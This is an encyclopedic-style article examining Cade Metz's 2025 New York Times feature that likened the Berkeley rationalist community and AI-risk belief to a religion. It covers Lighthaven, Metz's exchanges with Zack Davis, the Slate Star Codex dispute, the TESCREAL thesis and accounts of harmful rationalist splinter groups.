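# "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion": Cade Metz's 2025 New York Times article and the charge that AI-risk belief is a religion

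## What the article reported and claimed

On 4 August 2025 the New York Times published Cade Metz's *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, a feature about the rationalists, a San Francisco Bay Area community that was discussing the dangers of artificial intelligence years before ChatGPT existed. Metz, who covers technology for the paper, argued that this fairly obscure group has greatly influenced the companies building advanced AI and has come to look like a religion, with a headquarters he called a temple. In an audio commentary, he described the expectation that AI will soon match the human brain as "an argument based on faith".

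The charge that AI-risk belief is a religion contains two claims. One is that the rationalist community has the texts, rituals and sense of mission of a religion. The other is that rationalists' concern about AI risk (the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes control from it) rests on faith, without adequate evidence. Either claim could be true without the other. People who sing together every winter may still have good grounds for what they fear, and someone who belongs to no group may fear AI for no good reason. Most of Metz's reporting is about the community, but a few of his sentences, and the commentary, address the belief.

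### The rationalists and Lighthaven

These rationalists, who are unconnected with the philosophical school of Descartes, gathered around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, and around LessWrong, the website he founded. He had earlier helped to start what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which first aimed to develop artificial intelligence. By 2003, according to a history on MIRI's website that the student newspaper M-A Chronicle quotes, Yudkowsky had realised that aligning a smarter-than-human machine with human values would be a problem in its own right. MIRI has worked on that problem since.

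The community's founding text is the Sequences, a collection of Yudkowsky's essays from the late 2000s that runs to nearly 2,400 pages. It is mainly about how to reason well, especially how to notice and correct the biases that distort human judgement. In *Conversation Among Cade Metz Michael Vassar Jessica Taylor*, a published exchange with Metz and others, Zack M. Davis singles out as central the idea that a person can put a probability on any event, even one that has never happened before, such as an AI catastrophe. If someone does this well, about 70% of the many events they give a 70% chance should happen. Davis, a member of the community who has also criticised it, suspects that Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences partly because newcomers kept comparing talk of superintelligent machines to religion, which would mean that the comparison in Metz's headline is older than the community.

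Effective altruism is a separate movement that overlaps with the rationalists in people, funding and concerns. Its members try to work out how to do the most good with their donations and careers, and many think AI risk is the most important problem to work on.

Both groups meet at Lighthaven, a campus on Telegraph Avenue in Berkeley that used to be a budget hotel, the Rose Garden Inn. Metz opens the article there, calling the former hotel "a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence" and to humanity's future. He describes a gated complex of five buildings around a small park with rose bushes, stone fountains and neoclassical statues. The tallest building, Bayes House, has stained-glass windows on its top floor and is named after the eighteenth-century mathematician whose theorem the rationalists use as a model of how to update beliefs.

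Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs LessWrong, owns Lighthaven. According to its accounts, the venue hosts conferences and research programmes, and outside organisations put on almost all of the events there in 2025. They paid about $3.2 million that year, against expenses of about $3.6 million. The only two events Lightcone ran itself were a month-long residency for bloggers and LessOnline, a festival for people who write on the internet, which drew more than 600 visitors. None of this refutes Metz, since a religious building can also be rented out. But "temple" is his interpretation of a conference venue, and it rests largely on the stained glass.

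### The case Metz makes

The article first presents the rationalists as worth a newspaper reader's attention because of their influence. Metz names Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind (now Google's AI laboratory), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, a former researcher at OpenAI. He describes Elon Musk as a more distant sympathiser. The local news site SFist summarised the list in *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) by saying that the rationalists "have counted among their flock" these men. Metz uses the word "influence", which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

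The community agrees with Metz on this point. Lightcone Infrastructure told its donors in December 2025 that ideas from LessWrong had clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). Lightcone was asking for money and had reason to exaggerate its reach, so the figure deserves some caution. Still, the people Metz writes about make this claim more strongly than he does, so it would be odd to fault him for it.

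Metz also turns to the funders who made influence on this scale possible. The most notorious is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was convicted of fraud by a jury in 2023. The article calls him one of the primary financial backers of both movements. Mollie Gleiberman, an anthropologist who has studied effective altruism, describes in the article how the funding and the ideology are connected. Her comments matter to the argument because they suggest that the community gained its reach through rich donors who paid to spread its ideas, whether or not those ideas are correct.

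Metz adds that the movement "continues to prosper" despite the scandal, which was too optimistic about some parts of it. Four months later, Lightcone reported that it needed about $2 million to get through 2026 and that several of its former institutional funders had stopped or cut their support. It said it expected to shut down and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million.

Metz bases the comparison with religion on what people do on the campus. A group meets there every week to read and discuss the Sequences, and Metz likens the meetings to Bible study. In winter the rationalists hold a Secular Solstice, an evening of songs and speeches about humanity's past and future. Religion, according to Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, is "text and story and ritual", and the rationalists have all three.

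Even a political party or a military academy would pass Delio's test, since each has founding documents, a story about where it came from, and ceremonies. Her remark shows that the resemblance Metz noticed is real, but not whether the story is true, and she was not speaking as an authority on AI.

Metz presents the training programme MATS as a route from the community into jobs at AI companies and research organisations. MATS has held programmes at Lighthaven. According to a notice on the blog Astral Codex Ten, its early 2026 round offered twelve weeks of research with mentors, funding and offices in Berkeley and London. The programme is good evidence for the claim that the community is influential, because it shows how concern about AI risk turns into careers. But professional schools also prepare people for careers, so it is weak evidence of religion.

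Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher, explains in the article why the place feels "mythic" to those who spend time there. She comes closest to describing what it is like to take part, and she says people like to feel that their work belongs to a great story. Davis, writing to Metz on 20 August, did not deny the feeling but objected that many people had read the arguments and thought they made sense as a literal description of the world, and that a reporter who leaves this out cannot explain why they behave as they do.

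The harshest verdict comes from Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who watched both movements grow at the university and wrote a book about technology as a religion. The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*, a hostile commentary that welcomed the article, reprints his remarks. Given the billions at stake and the lives that the group's "eccentric vision" could transform, Epstein asks, "how much more cult-y does it have to be" to count as a cult? This is a strange criterion, because scholars and former members usually identify cults by how they treat their members, such as whether they isolate them or punish those who leave, while Epstein's reasons concern the group's wealth and its effect on everybody else.

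Metz mentions allegations of sexual harassment in the community's shared homes, and says that its interest in race science and eugenics has drawn complaints. He leaves out the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalists and whose members are accused of several killings. He would hardly have done so if he were determined to make the rationalists look like a cult. SFist found the omission remarkable and even wondered whether the article was a favour to the rationalists, though it noted that the Times had covered the Zizians at length in July.

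### From the community to the belief

Epstein's second remark is about what rationalists believe, rather than what they do, who funds them or whom they have influenced. He says cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to "ignore their common sense about problems in the here and now" and focus on "some fantastical future". By calling the future "fantastical", he assumes the danger is unrealistic without arguing for it. If advanced AI really might kill everyone within a few decades, focusing on that risk is consistent with common sense, and the comparison with fundamentalism is no longer much of a criticism.

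One of Metz's own sentences does the same thing less explicitly. It begins "Whether they are right or wrong in their near-religious concerns about A.I.", and goes on to say that the tech industry is reckoning with the rationalists' beliefs. The opening words leave open whether the concerns are correct, but "near-religious" may partly imply an answer, depending on what it means. It could describe how strongly people hold the concern and how much they organise their lives around it, which is a fact about the community. It could also mean that they hold it as believers hold articles of faith.

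Eight days after the article was published, Davis, who signs as ZMD, interviewed Metz and asked, more or less, what he meant by "near-religious". Davis published the transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. Davis said the sentence would have been perfectly informative without the adjective. Metz first replied that people in the community use the same language and stronger. He then defended the adjective as a description of the evidence, saying that nobody can show how today's technology would get to the point of destroying humanity, and that lay readers need to understand that the argument is on some level "a leap of faith".

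The audio commentary is more explicit. Metz opens it by saying that many in Silicon Valley expect AI to match the powers of the human brain soon, although "we have no hard evidence that will happen", and he concludes that their argument is based on faith. This is a claim about a forecast, not about a danger. Many executives expect human-level AI within a few years and look forward to it, while someone who thinks it is decades away can still consider it the greatest threat humanity faces. Metz is also describing "many in Silicon Valley", a much larger group than the rationalists. Even if he were right about the forecast, the case for AI risk would need to be examined separately.

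Metz reports the belief that AI could improve people's lives if it doesn't wipe them out first, but he gives hardly any space to the reasons people have for believing it. He writes that the rationalists have worried for a long time and that powerful people listen to them, but doesn't explain why a machine more capable than its makers might be hard to control, or what measurements of AI progress look like. He also gives little room to his own grounds for doubt. In the interview, he pointed out that trend lines sometimes slow down or stop, and ZMD answered that it would have been great to have that in the article. A feature about a subculture doesn't have to settle a technical dispute, but if it leaves out the arguments on both sides, it has little basis for telling readers that one side is relying on faith.

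### Some details against the record

Metz reports that the hotel cost $16.5 million and that a deposit from Bankman-Fried was returned. The price is consistent with what is known of the financing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided a $20 million mortgage, and about $3.5 million of it went to renovation.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote that FTX had covered a $1 million escrow deposit, money that a third party holds while a sale goes through. The sale closed on 4 November 2022 and the deposit was due to go back to FTX, but FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later, before collecting it. In May 2024 the companies in the FTX bankruptcy sued Lightcone and its parent charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference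 venue* reports that their filings described the $1 million as an unpaid loan. Habryka replied that the title company still held the money, that it had never belonged to Lightcone, and that no FTX funds had gone into the purchase.

Lightcone had also received about $4 million in FTX grants, which it had mostly spent before FTX collapsed. It later settled with the FTX estate, using $1.7 million that Tallinn helped to provide. "Returned" therefore simplifies what happened, although Habryka's account supports the main implication, that Bankman-Fried's money did not buy the building.

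The article makes a plainer mistake in calling Roko's Basilisk "a Rationalist belief". It was a thought experiment posted in 2010 on LessWrong, the rationalists' website, by a user called Roko, who suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped create it. Yudkowsky, the community's founder, attacked the post, deleted it and banned the subject from the site for several years. This small mistake matters because a vengeful being that judges people by their past devotion is the most religious-sounding idea anyone has connected with the group, and calling it a belief presents it as doctrine.

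The article also brings up the removal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. Two of the directors who voted for it had ties to effective altruism, but the board did not publicly cite fear of AI as its reason. It said Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". A law firm later reviewed the decision for OpenAI. According to the company's summary, published in March 2024, the firm attributed the vote to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concern about product safety or the pace of development.

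## How rationalists and other critics responded

Many rationalists distrusted Metz long before he wrote about Lighthaven. After Davis met him at a protest in February 2024, people Davis knew said that talking to journalists was generally fine, but advised against talking to Metz, whom they called "unusually hostile and untrustworthy". Their distrust went back to Metz's 2021 article about the blog Slate Star Codex.

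### The quarrel over Slate Star Codex

The blog's author was a psychiatrist who wrote as Scott Alexander and had a large following among rationalists and in the tech industry. According to Alexander (2020), a Times reporter told him in June 2020 that he was planning a mostly positive piece about the blog as a gathering place for people in tech and its early coverage of the coronavirus. The reporter was Metz, who had also learned Alexander's surname and meant to print it. Alexander explained in *Statement on New York Times Article* that he had left his surname off since he began blogging in college. He deleted the blog to keep his writing separate from his work with patients, and about 8,000 people signed a petition asking the Times to respect his wish to keep his surname private. He then left his clinic, opened his own practice and, in early 2021, started blogging again under his full name,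 Scott Siskind.

Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out that February. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had spent many hours helping Metz with it, was disappointed. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) found no false statements in the article but objected that Metz constantly hinted at bad beliefs and motives through his choice of words and by leaving out relevant facts. For instance, Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Charles Murray and then brought up Murray's views about race and IQ, but in the post in question Alexander agreed with Murray about poverty and a basic income. Metz also left out that several rationalists had been right about covid in early 2020, although he had told Aaronson that this was one of his reasons for wanting to write about them.

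The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* pointed out that people were often arguing about different things. A reader could object to printing Alexander's name and still find the article accurate, or the reverse. Metz has a reasonable case for printing the name, which anyone could find through Google, as even Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* acknowledged. Reason objected that the Times had recently granted anonymity to other people in roughly similar situations.

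Davis put both issues to Metz in March 2024 and published the exchange as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Metz said that finding the surname took him less than five minutes, that Alexander was influential enough to write about, and that the paper withholds facts only for a very good reason, such as danger in a war zone. He said that the Murray passage was true and that the community often discussed "those areas". Metz was defending the passage's accuracy, but Aaronson's objection was that two true sentences, placed next to each other, can lead readers to a conclusion that the cited post doesn't support.

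They also argued about Kelsey Piper, a journalist close to the community. Metz had written that she thought it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters, and wanted him to prove statistically which side was right. When Davis asked her, Piper said she had told Metz she disliked it when journalists just find one person with each opinion. She had suggested he check reader surveys to see whether the blog was a gateway to right-wing extremism. Her account is closer to Metz's paraphrase than Davis had assumed, and Metz says he checked the passage with her before publication. But Metz had left out her reason, that the accusation could be tested. He and Davis later had much the same disagreement about AI.

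### The interview of August 2025

On 12 August 2025, Davis objected to the word "near-religious" and told Metz that he wasn't asking for a puff piece about people he had also criticised.

Metz defended the word mainly as a warning to lay readers. He said that when they hear AI could destroy humanity, they take it at face value, as though ChatGPT were about to jump out at them. Davis interrupted to say that this wasn't the argument. Metz replied that that was exactly his point, and went on to call the argument a leap of faith.

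Davis then turned to the audio commentary, in which Metz had said much the same about forecasts of human-level AI. Davis said the forecasters had written hundreds of thousands of words explaining why they thought powerful AI was possible and might come soon. "That's an argument," Metz answered, and added that we don't know how to get there. Davis agreed that nobody knows, and asked whether Metz saw the difference between an "uncertain probabilistic argument" and a "leap of faith". "I didn't say that," Metz replied, although he had used the phrase "leap of faith" moments before. An uncertain forecast can still rest on reasons that other people can examine, as when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

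According to the transcript, where Davis appears as ZMD, he offered Metz three alternatives to calling the argument faith. A reporter could disagree with it, quote experts who disagree, or say that the people making it are dishonest or fooling themselves. Metz said he had already given his response, and that they were "just saying the same thing". When Davis mentioned METR, an organisation that measures how quickly AI models improve, Metz pointed out that it had also found AI tools slowing programmers down.

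The most difficult example for Metz was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI and a central figure in Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Metz had broken the story that Hinton was leaving Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers. Hinton considers the threat to humanity more likely than not, and Davis said Hinton clearly hadn't learned this from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the Yudkowsky novel that has drawn many people into the community. Metz answered that he had pushed back on much of what Hinton said, and that many of Hinton's students disagreed with their teacher. He said that smart and experienced people working on the same technology "completely disagree on what is happening". But he added that this community had also driven a lot of events, and that people needed to understand that.

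Experts do disagree about AI risk, and the community does have influence, but neither fact shows that the belief rests on faith. Readers should be told about the dispute, and it would be strange to describe half of the experts as believers. The community's influence doesn't establish whether Hinton has good reasons for his belief.

Metz could have made a stronger case for his position. The famous scientists who predict a catastrophe can't describe in detail how it would happen, the way an engineer can when predicting that a bridge will collapse, because they are reasoning about machines that nobody has built. Readers may assume that they can. And if one small, well-funded community spread the idea through the industry, the number of insiders who now repeat it is weaker evidence than it looks, because they didn't all reach it independently, though Hinton did.

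Davis could say that not knowing how powerful AI might be built is a reason to be less confident on either side. Someone who is sure that no dangerous AI will arrive soon is also making a prediction about machines that don't exist yet, and should give reasons for it. A newspaper that calls only one of these predictions "faith" has taken a side without telling its readers.

Metz and Davis talked past each other because they agreed about the premise. Metz kept repeating that nobody knows how to build such an AI, which Davis had granted almost at once. Davis wanted to know why this meant that people who fear such an AI are relying on faith, and Metz never explained. He seemed to think they were discussing how to put a shared point in plain language. Davis has the better case, because "nobody knows how this would happen" is already plain and is more accurate than attributing the fear to faith.

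### The emails and a second conversation

On 20 August Davis tried again, in an email of about 2,000 words. He copied it to Michael Vassar, who used to run the organisation that became MIRI; Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher; and Benjamin Hoffman. Davis traced the disagreement to a remark Metz had made about the future on a 2021 podcast: "because we don't know, we can make any claim we want". He answered that this ignores probabilities, since others can track whose predictions turn out better. He added that Times readers already understand this from weather reports and sports betting.

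He also noticed that Metz's distrust of trend lines resembled Yudkowsky's. Paul Christiano expects AI to improve fairly gradually, but Yudkowsky has argued against him that progress is more likely to come in sudden jumps. Someone can therefore doubt the trend lines and still be extremely worried about AI.

Davis was not defending the most dramatic forecasts either. He named Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who expected language models to level off and more brain-like systems to overtake them. Taylor had argued in 2019 that people have incentives to invent reasons for expecting AI soon, and Vassar suspected that METR's measurements were bogus. People close to the community felt free to express these doubts, whether or not they were justified. This is only weak evidence against the idea of a creed, because believers in an apocalypse have often disagreed about its date.

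In the email, Davis wrote that the phrase "techno-religion" fits the work of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and envisioned immortality and superintelligence, much better than it fits Yudkowsky's essays, yet Yudkowsky produced a movement. Davis thought this was because people used to science and technology found Yudkowsky's way of reasoning credible, but a comparison of two men can't settle the question. Vassar later suggested to Metz that demand for apocalyptic warnings grows faster than credit for correct predictions, an explanation that would fit Metz's article rather well.

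Metz had also reminded Davis of a diary entry he wrote at seventeen, which said that dreams of a technological utopia were "a lot like religious stories of salvation", only more plausible. Davis now called this an educated layman's mistaken first reaction. The entry supports Metz's claim that rationalists make the comparison themselves, but in the same sentence Davis distinguished the two by their plausibility.

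Metz replied the next morning that Davis had explained his position well and that he wanted to explain it to others, but that other people's positions were also worth representing. He proposed a group discussion, and on 2 October he met Davis, Vassar and Taylor in person.

Metz asked there why people in the community compare it to a religion but get upset when he quotes an outsider who does. Taylor said that religious groups such as the Mormons don't try to defend their beliefs from generally accepted scientific premises, whereas rationalists do. This is a little unfair to theologians, many of whom argue at length from reason, and being willing to argue doesn't make the arguments good. Davis suggested a more useful test, which is to open the Sequences and see whether they appeal to reasoning and experiments or to divine revelation. Metz objected that the text is almost mystical in places.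 Taylor agreed that it has mystical elements, and Davis conceded that a group debating what its canonical text means is like a religion in that respect.

Davis conceded much more near the end. He said that Vassar's aim in 2009 had been to help people become saner and more rational, and that the project had instead become a "doomsday cult", but he added at once that "doomsday is still real". He therefore accepted a harsh version of the claim about the community but rejected the claim about the belief. Metz asked several times why it had become a doomsday cult, and Davis said he was terrified that Metz would leave out his statement that doomsday was still real.

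Metz was working on a book and assured them that it would be different from his articles. He had said in September that he was writing a Times profile of Yudkowsky, but it went to his colleague Kevin Roose, and Metz wouldn't comment when Davis asked why. In May 2026 he returned to the subject of religion in an article about how San Francisco's AI developers had dismissed warnings from Pope Leo. New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Jeremy Nixon, a co-founder of a house for programmers called A.G.I. House, says he has met a generation of scientists who shunned traditional religion in favour of technology. Nixon is an insider, and his comparison is about people who build AI, whether or not they fear it.

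### Readers and harsher critics

The comments under the August interview on LessWrong ranged from sympathy to contempt. One reader called Metz a scoundrel who deserved no more attention. Another thought he understood the arguments and only wanted to keep "these weirdos" from gaining status. Someone replied that this explanation was too self-centred to be the real one. A third reader tried, with low confidence, to make the best case for Metz, suggesting that he believes his framing, as do most of the people he respects, and that he thinks journalists who cover powerful people should put criticism ahead of neutrality.

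The most original comment was that rationalists and other Times readers may hear "near-religious" differently. Rationalists often have a low opinion of religion, so they hear it as "not based on evidence". Many Times readers are religious and may hear something milder: that the danger concerns the end of the world, that fighting it is a moral duty, or that a community has formed around it. The commenter added that a reporter who wanted to needle rationalists while looking fair to everyone else would choose this metaphor. Some readers may well have taken the article in the milder sense, but Metz told ZMD that the word referred to a gap in the argument, which is how the rationalists had understood it.

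Other critics thought Metz had been too kind. SFist wanted at least a brief paragraph on the Zizians, and repeated what Yudkowsky had told the Times about them in July, that early rationalists thought it important to tolerate weird people and that some of those who came "turned out to be genuinely crazy". A week after Metz's article, Ozy Brennan, who led the Solstice ceremony it describes, published "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", a long essay on why a community devoted to clear thinking has been home to groups with very strange beliefs, including some who claimed to deal with demons. Brennan may not have been responding to Metz, but the essay discusses the problem more bluntly than the Times had.

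The Nerd Reich went furthest, calling Lighthaven a cult compound and placing it in a Californian tradition with Jim Jones's Peoples Temple and the Manson Family. Both groups killed people, and the newsletter offers no evidence of anything comparable at Lighthaven. It argues that young tech workers who are cut off from traditional religion join because they want their lives to have meaning, and because it's more fun to imagine that they are saving the universe than to admit that they "are just working in tech". Some of them may well feel this way, but that doesn't show whether the danger from AI is real, and The Nerd Reich doesn't discuss the arguments that it is.

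## The argument that AI-risk belief is a religion

Nearly nine years before Metz's article, Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, told a web conference in Zagreb that belief in AI risk was a form of religion. He also discussed the arguments for AI risk, which many people who have made the comparison since have not done. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* describes how a machine might redesign itself until it far surpassed its makers, then destroy them while pursuing goals they hadn't intended.

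### A god that people would build

In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), Cegłowski describes two ways of judging a strange claim. Taking the inside view means examining the argument, and taking the outside view means looking at the people who make it. In his example, visitors in robes come to your door and warn that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour you may be unable to refute them, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so Cegłowski thinks you should conclude that they are a cult.

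Cegłowski starts with eleven objections to the argument itself. One is that intelligence may not be something anyone can increase without limit, and another is that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, couldn't talk a cat into a carrier. He then turns to the believers, saying that atheists who would never start out believing in God can get the same comfort by imagining that they will build one. The machine would be all-knowing and all-powerful, and either benevolent or a devil, depending on how well the programmers had done their job. The believers feel that they must act now, and they need money. Cegłowski counts four ways in which a superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal. He concludes that ideas with this much religious appeal are hard to give up.

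The outside view is a reasonable precaution for anyone who has been talked into things before, but it can't show whether a group's beliefs are true. Cegłowski's opening story is about physicists who wondered in 1945 whether the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. They could have looked like a cult from the outside, since they were a small group of very clever people living in a secret desert compound and worrying about the end of the world, but they settled the question by calculating.

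The talk is still popular. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended it in June 2026 and quoted Cegłowski's line that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". His original sentence continues "given our current technology", which is an important qualification now that the talk is ten years old.

Greg Epstein, the Harvard chaplain whom Metz quoted, treats the whole technology industry as a religion in his book *Tech Agnostic*. By that definition, an engineer who has never worried about AI would belong to the religion as much as Yudkowsky does. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein recalls his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi who liked to say that there was no God but "I never said there wouldn't be one in the future". In May 2026 Epstein told the Times, in remarks reproduced by New Savanna (2026), that Big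 Tech has its own theology and rites.

Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, argued in 2023 that much of the excitement about superintelligence recycles religious ideas and that most of the secular people building AI don't realise it, according to the opening of her article reproduced in Queen Mary University of London's *Silicon Valley's vision for AI?* Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at the university, told Samuel this could be dangerous because people will do harm for the sake of something they hold sacred. Christianity Today quotes Samuel's summary of the creed, which is that we may not have much time, so we need to bet on something that can save us, and that we should bet everything because the stakes are so high.

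People who believed they lived below a failing dam would reason the same way, and nobody would call them religious unless the dam was sound. So Samuel's summary can't show that belief in AI risk is a matter of faith unless someone also examines the evidence for the risk.

By 2025 Samuel was making a more careful claim. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, she compares the debate to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, while their opponents think AI is a normal technology that society can adapt to, as it did to electricity. She says each side has a worldview made up of assumptions, evidence, ways of making predictions, and values. The headline is harsher than the essay, in which Samuel writes that she found many of the doomers'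 arguments "alarmingly compelling".

### The TESCREAL thesis and the two camps

The most ambitious version of the charge comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist. In 2023 they grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Extropians and cosmists hope our descendants will merge with machines and settle space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence. The other three movements are rationalism, effective altruism, and longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority.

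Torres calls this bundle a secular religion, which is an old idea. According to the Social Science Research Council's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026), Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", hoped in 1904 that eugenics would become a religious tenet of the future. He meant that a science could guide people in politics and in whom they married, as religion does. A secular religion in this sense has authority over people's lives without requiring belief in a god.

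*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, published by Religion News Service in May 2026, includes Torres's reasons. Torres says the movements promise immortality and a paradise without suffering, which humans will build "in the literal heavens". Torres compares the arrival of superhuman AI to the Rapture and an AI catastrophe to the Last Judgement, and says people who have their bodies frozen are hoping for resurrection. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian and has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" after they left the church. This probably makes them quick to notice the parallels, but it doesn't show that other people came to these ideas for the same reason.

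Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies AI, told Religion News Service that the thesis is highly polemical and ignores the parts of AI's history that don't fit. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, grants in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, much as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting all of them. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

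Brennan also answers Torres and Cegłowski's accusation that believers multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of future people until nothing else seems to matter. Philosophers do discuss such cases, mostly as paradoxes they would like to escape. But people who have changed careers because of AI generally expect it to arrive soon, and hardly any think the chance of disaster is as low as one in a billion, so their disagreement with Torres about priorities is largely about facts.

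Metz has also applied the comparison to people who look forward to superhuman AI. *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo's warnings are dismissed* (Metz, 2026) describes how developers in San Francisco reacted to the pope's letter about the technology. In passages quoted by New Savanna, Jeremy Nixon of A.G.I. House tells Metz that AI will do what many religions say their gods can do, and likens it to the Second Coming. Rayan Krishnan, who runs a company that tests AI models, says that people talk about building "a machine God" and aren't joking. If anyone in this debate deserves to be called religious for their beliefs, it is these enthusiasts, who describe themselves that way.

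AI enthusiasts also make the religion charge against their opponents. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, the investor Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", although Yudkowsky and most other advocates of AI safety had condemned the attack.

Torres answers that the two camps share one faith and disagree about when and how paradise should arrive. There is good evidence for part of this. Torres points out in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that Yudkowsky and Soares oppose superintelligence only in the near future. Yudkowsky likewise told Samuel that there is "literally nothing else our species can bet on" if it wants to colonise the galaxies. Brennan admits that the camps resemble each other, joking that what Lutherans hate most is a different kind of Lutheran, but replies that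 their disagreement is large, because Andreessen expects something like another internet while many people who work on AI safety expect either extinction or a civilisation of immortals.

However, Torres, the best-known advocate of the religion charge, also believes that the race to build human-level AI will end in human extinction if it succeeds, and supports a moratorium on AI research. Torres rejects the hope of a posthuman paradise, so a person can fear extinction from AI without sharing the faith.

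### Two definitions of religion

Whether the community is a religion depends on what the word means. Some scholars define religion by what it does for people, such as giving them shared texts, rituals and a purpose. Others define it by what its followers believe. Edward Tylor, a Victorian anthropologist, proposed belief in spiritual beings as the minimum definition.

In December 2025, nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley concert hall for the Secular Solstice, with a band and a choir of 28, according to *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Ian Duncan's critical history of the rationalists (2026). They recited words written for the occasion, and the chandeliers went out one by one. Duncan writes that many of them worked for organisations trying either to build AI or to contain it.

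By the functional definition, this is a fairly elaborate religious service. The sense of purpose is also real, and can be very personal. Mike Blume, who lived in the first rationalist group house, told Brennan for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* that on tired mornings he would remind himself that the future of the observable universe depended on him getting out of bed and learning to program.

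The gathering isn't religious by Tylor's definition. The songs and speeches are about people, and no god or spirit is expected to hear them. A superintelligence might be as powerful as a god, but it would be a machine that obeyed the laws of physics. Most of the people in the hall would have been worried about it, not praying to it. Calling it a god would mean counting any sufficiently powerful being as one, including an advanced alien.

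Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* suggests that talk of superintelligence reflects three convictions also found in Christianity, none of which requires a god: that history is the perfecting of mind, that this perfection is inevitable or close, and that reaching it may endanger everything human. This description fits some of the enthusiasts well, but it fits Yudkowsky less well because he is campaigning to stop superintelligence and so must think that people can prevent it.

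Brennan, who led the Solstice that Metz described, accepts the functional comparison and doesn't mind it. Brennan writes that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if working together for a better world makes a community a religion, they are "all for religion". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the singing is sinister, but it would not rebut evidence that the community harms its members. Brennan themself went looking for such evidence.

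### Brennan's account of the harmful groups

For the August 2025 essay on rationalist cults, Brennan interviewed ten people who had been involved with groups on the edges of the community, along with others who knew its early years. They found perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. The Zizians were the worst, and six people died violently in events connected with them. At Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology, some researchers began by using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and rival factions eventually fought each other with occult rituals.

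Academics who study such groups often treat the beliefs as secondary and blame threats, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed. Brennan is convinced that the Zizians became violent because they believed in an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) under which they should always escalate when threatened. The Zizians had argued for this theory for years before anyone was hurt. But Brennan admits that this account of the group's inner life is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview.

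Brennan traces the trouble partly to the Sequences, which seem to promise readers that they can learn to think better and join a small elite who will shape the future. This appeals especially to people who are ill, poor or lonely, and who can't easily leave a group that mistreats them. Rationalists also admire people who act on unusual conclusions. Jessica Taylor told Brennan that some people who give up on ordinary experts can't reach good conclusions alone and end up relying on a less conventional authority. The belief about AI makes this worse, because people who think extinction is close, and that they aren't well enough to help prevent it, may submit to almost any treatment meant to fix them. Even a quarrel about washing the dishes can seem to matter to the whole future.

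Brennan thinks that goals in the outside world protect a group, because its members can see when they are failing. Members of the groups that went wrong remembered spending their days in tense conversations about each other's motives, which could last ten hours, while people from Blume's house remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and scrambling thirty eggs in a wok. Blume was depressed and unemployed when he arrived, and he believed in the cause as much as anyone, but he learned skills and got better.

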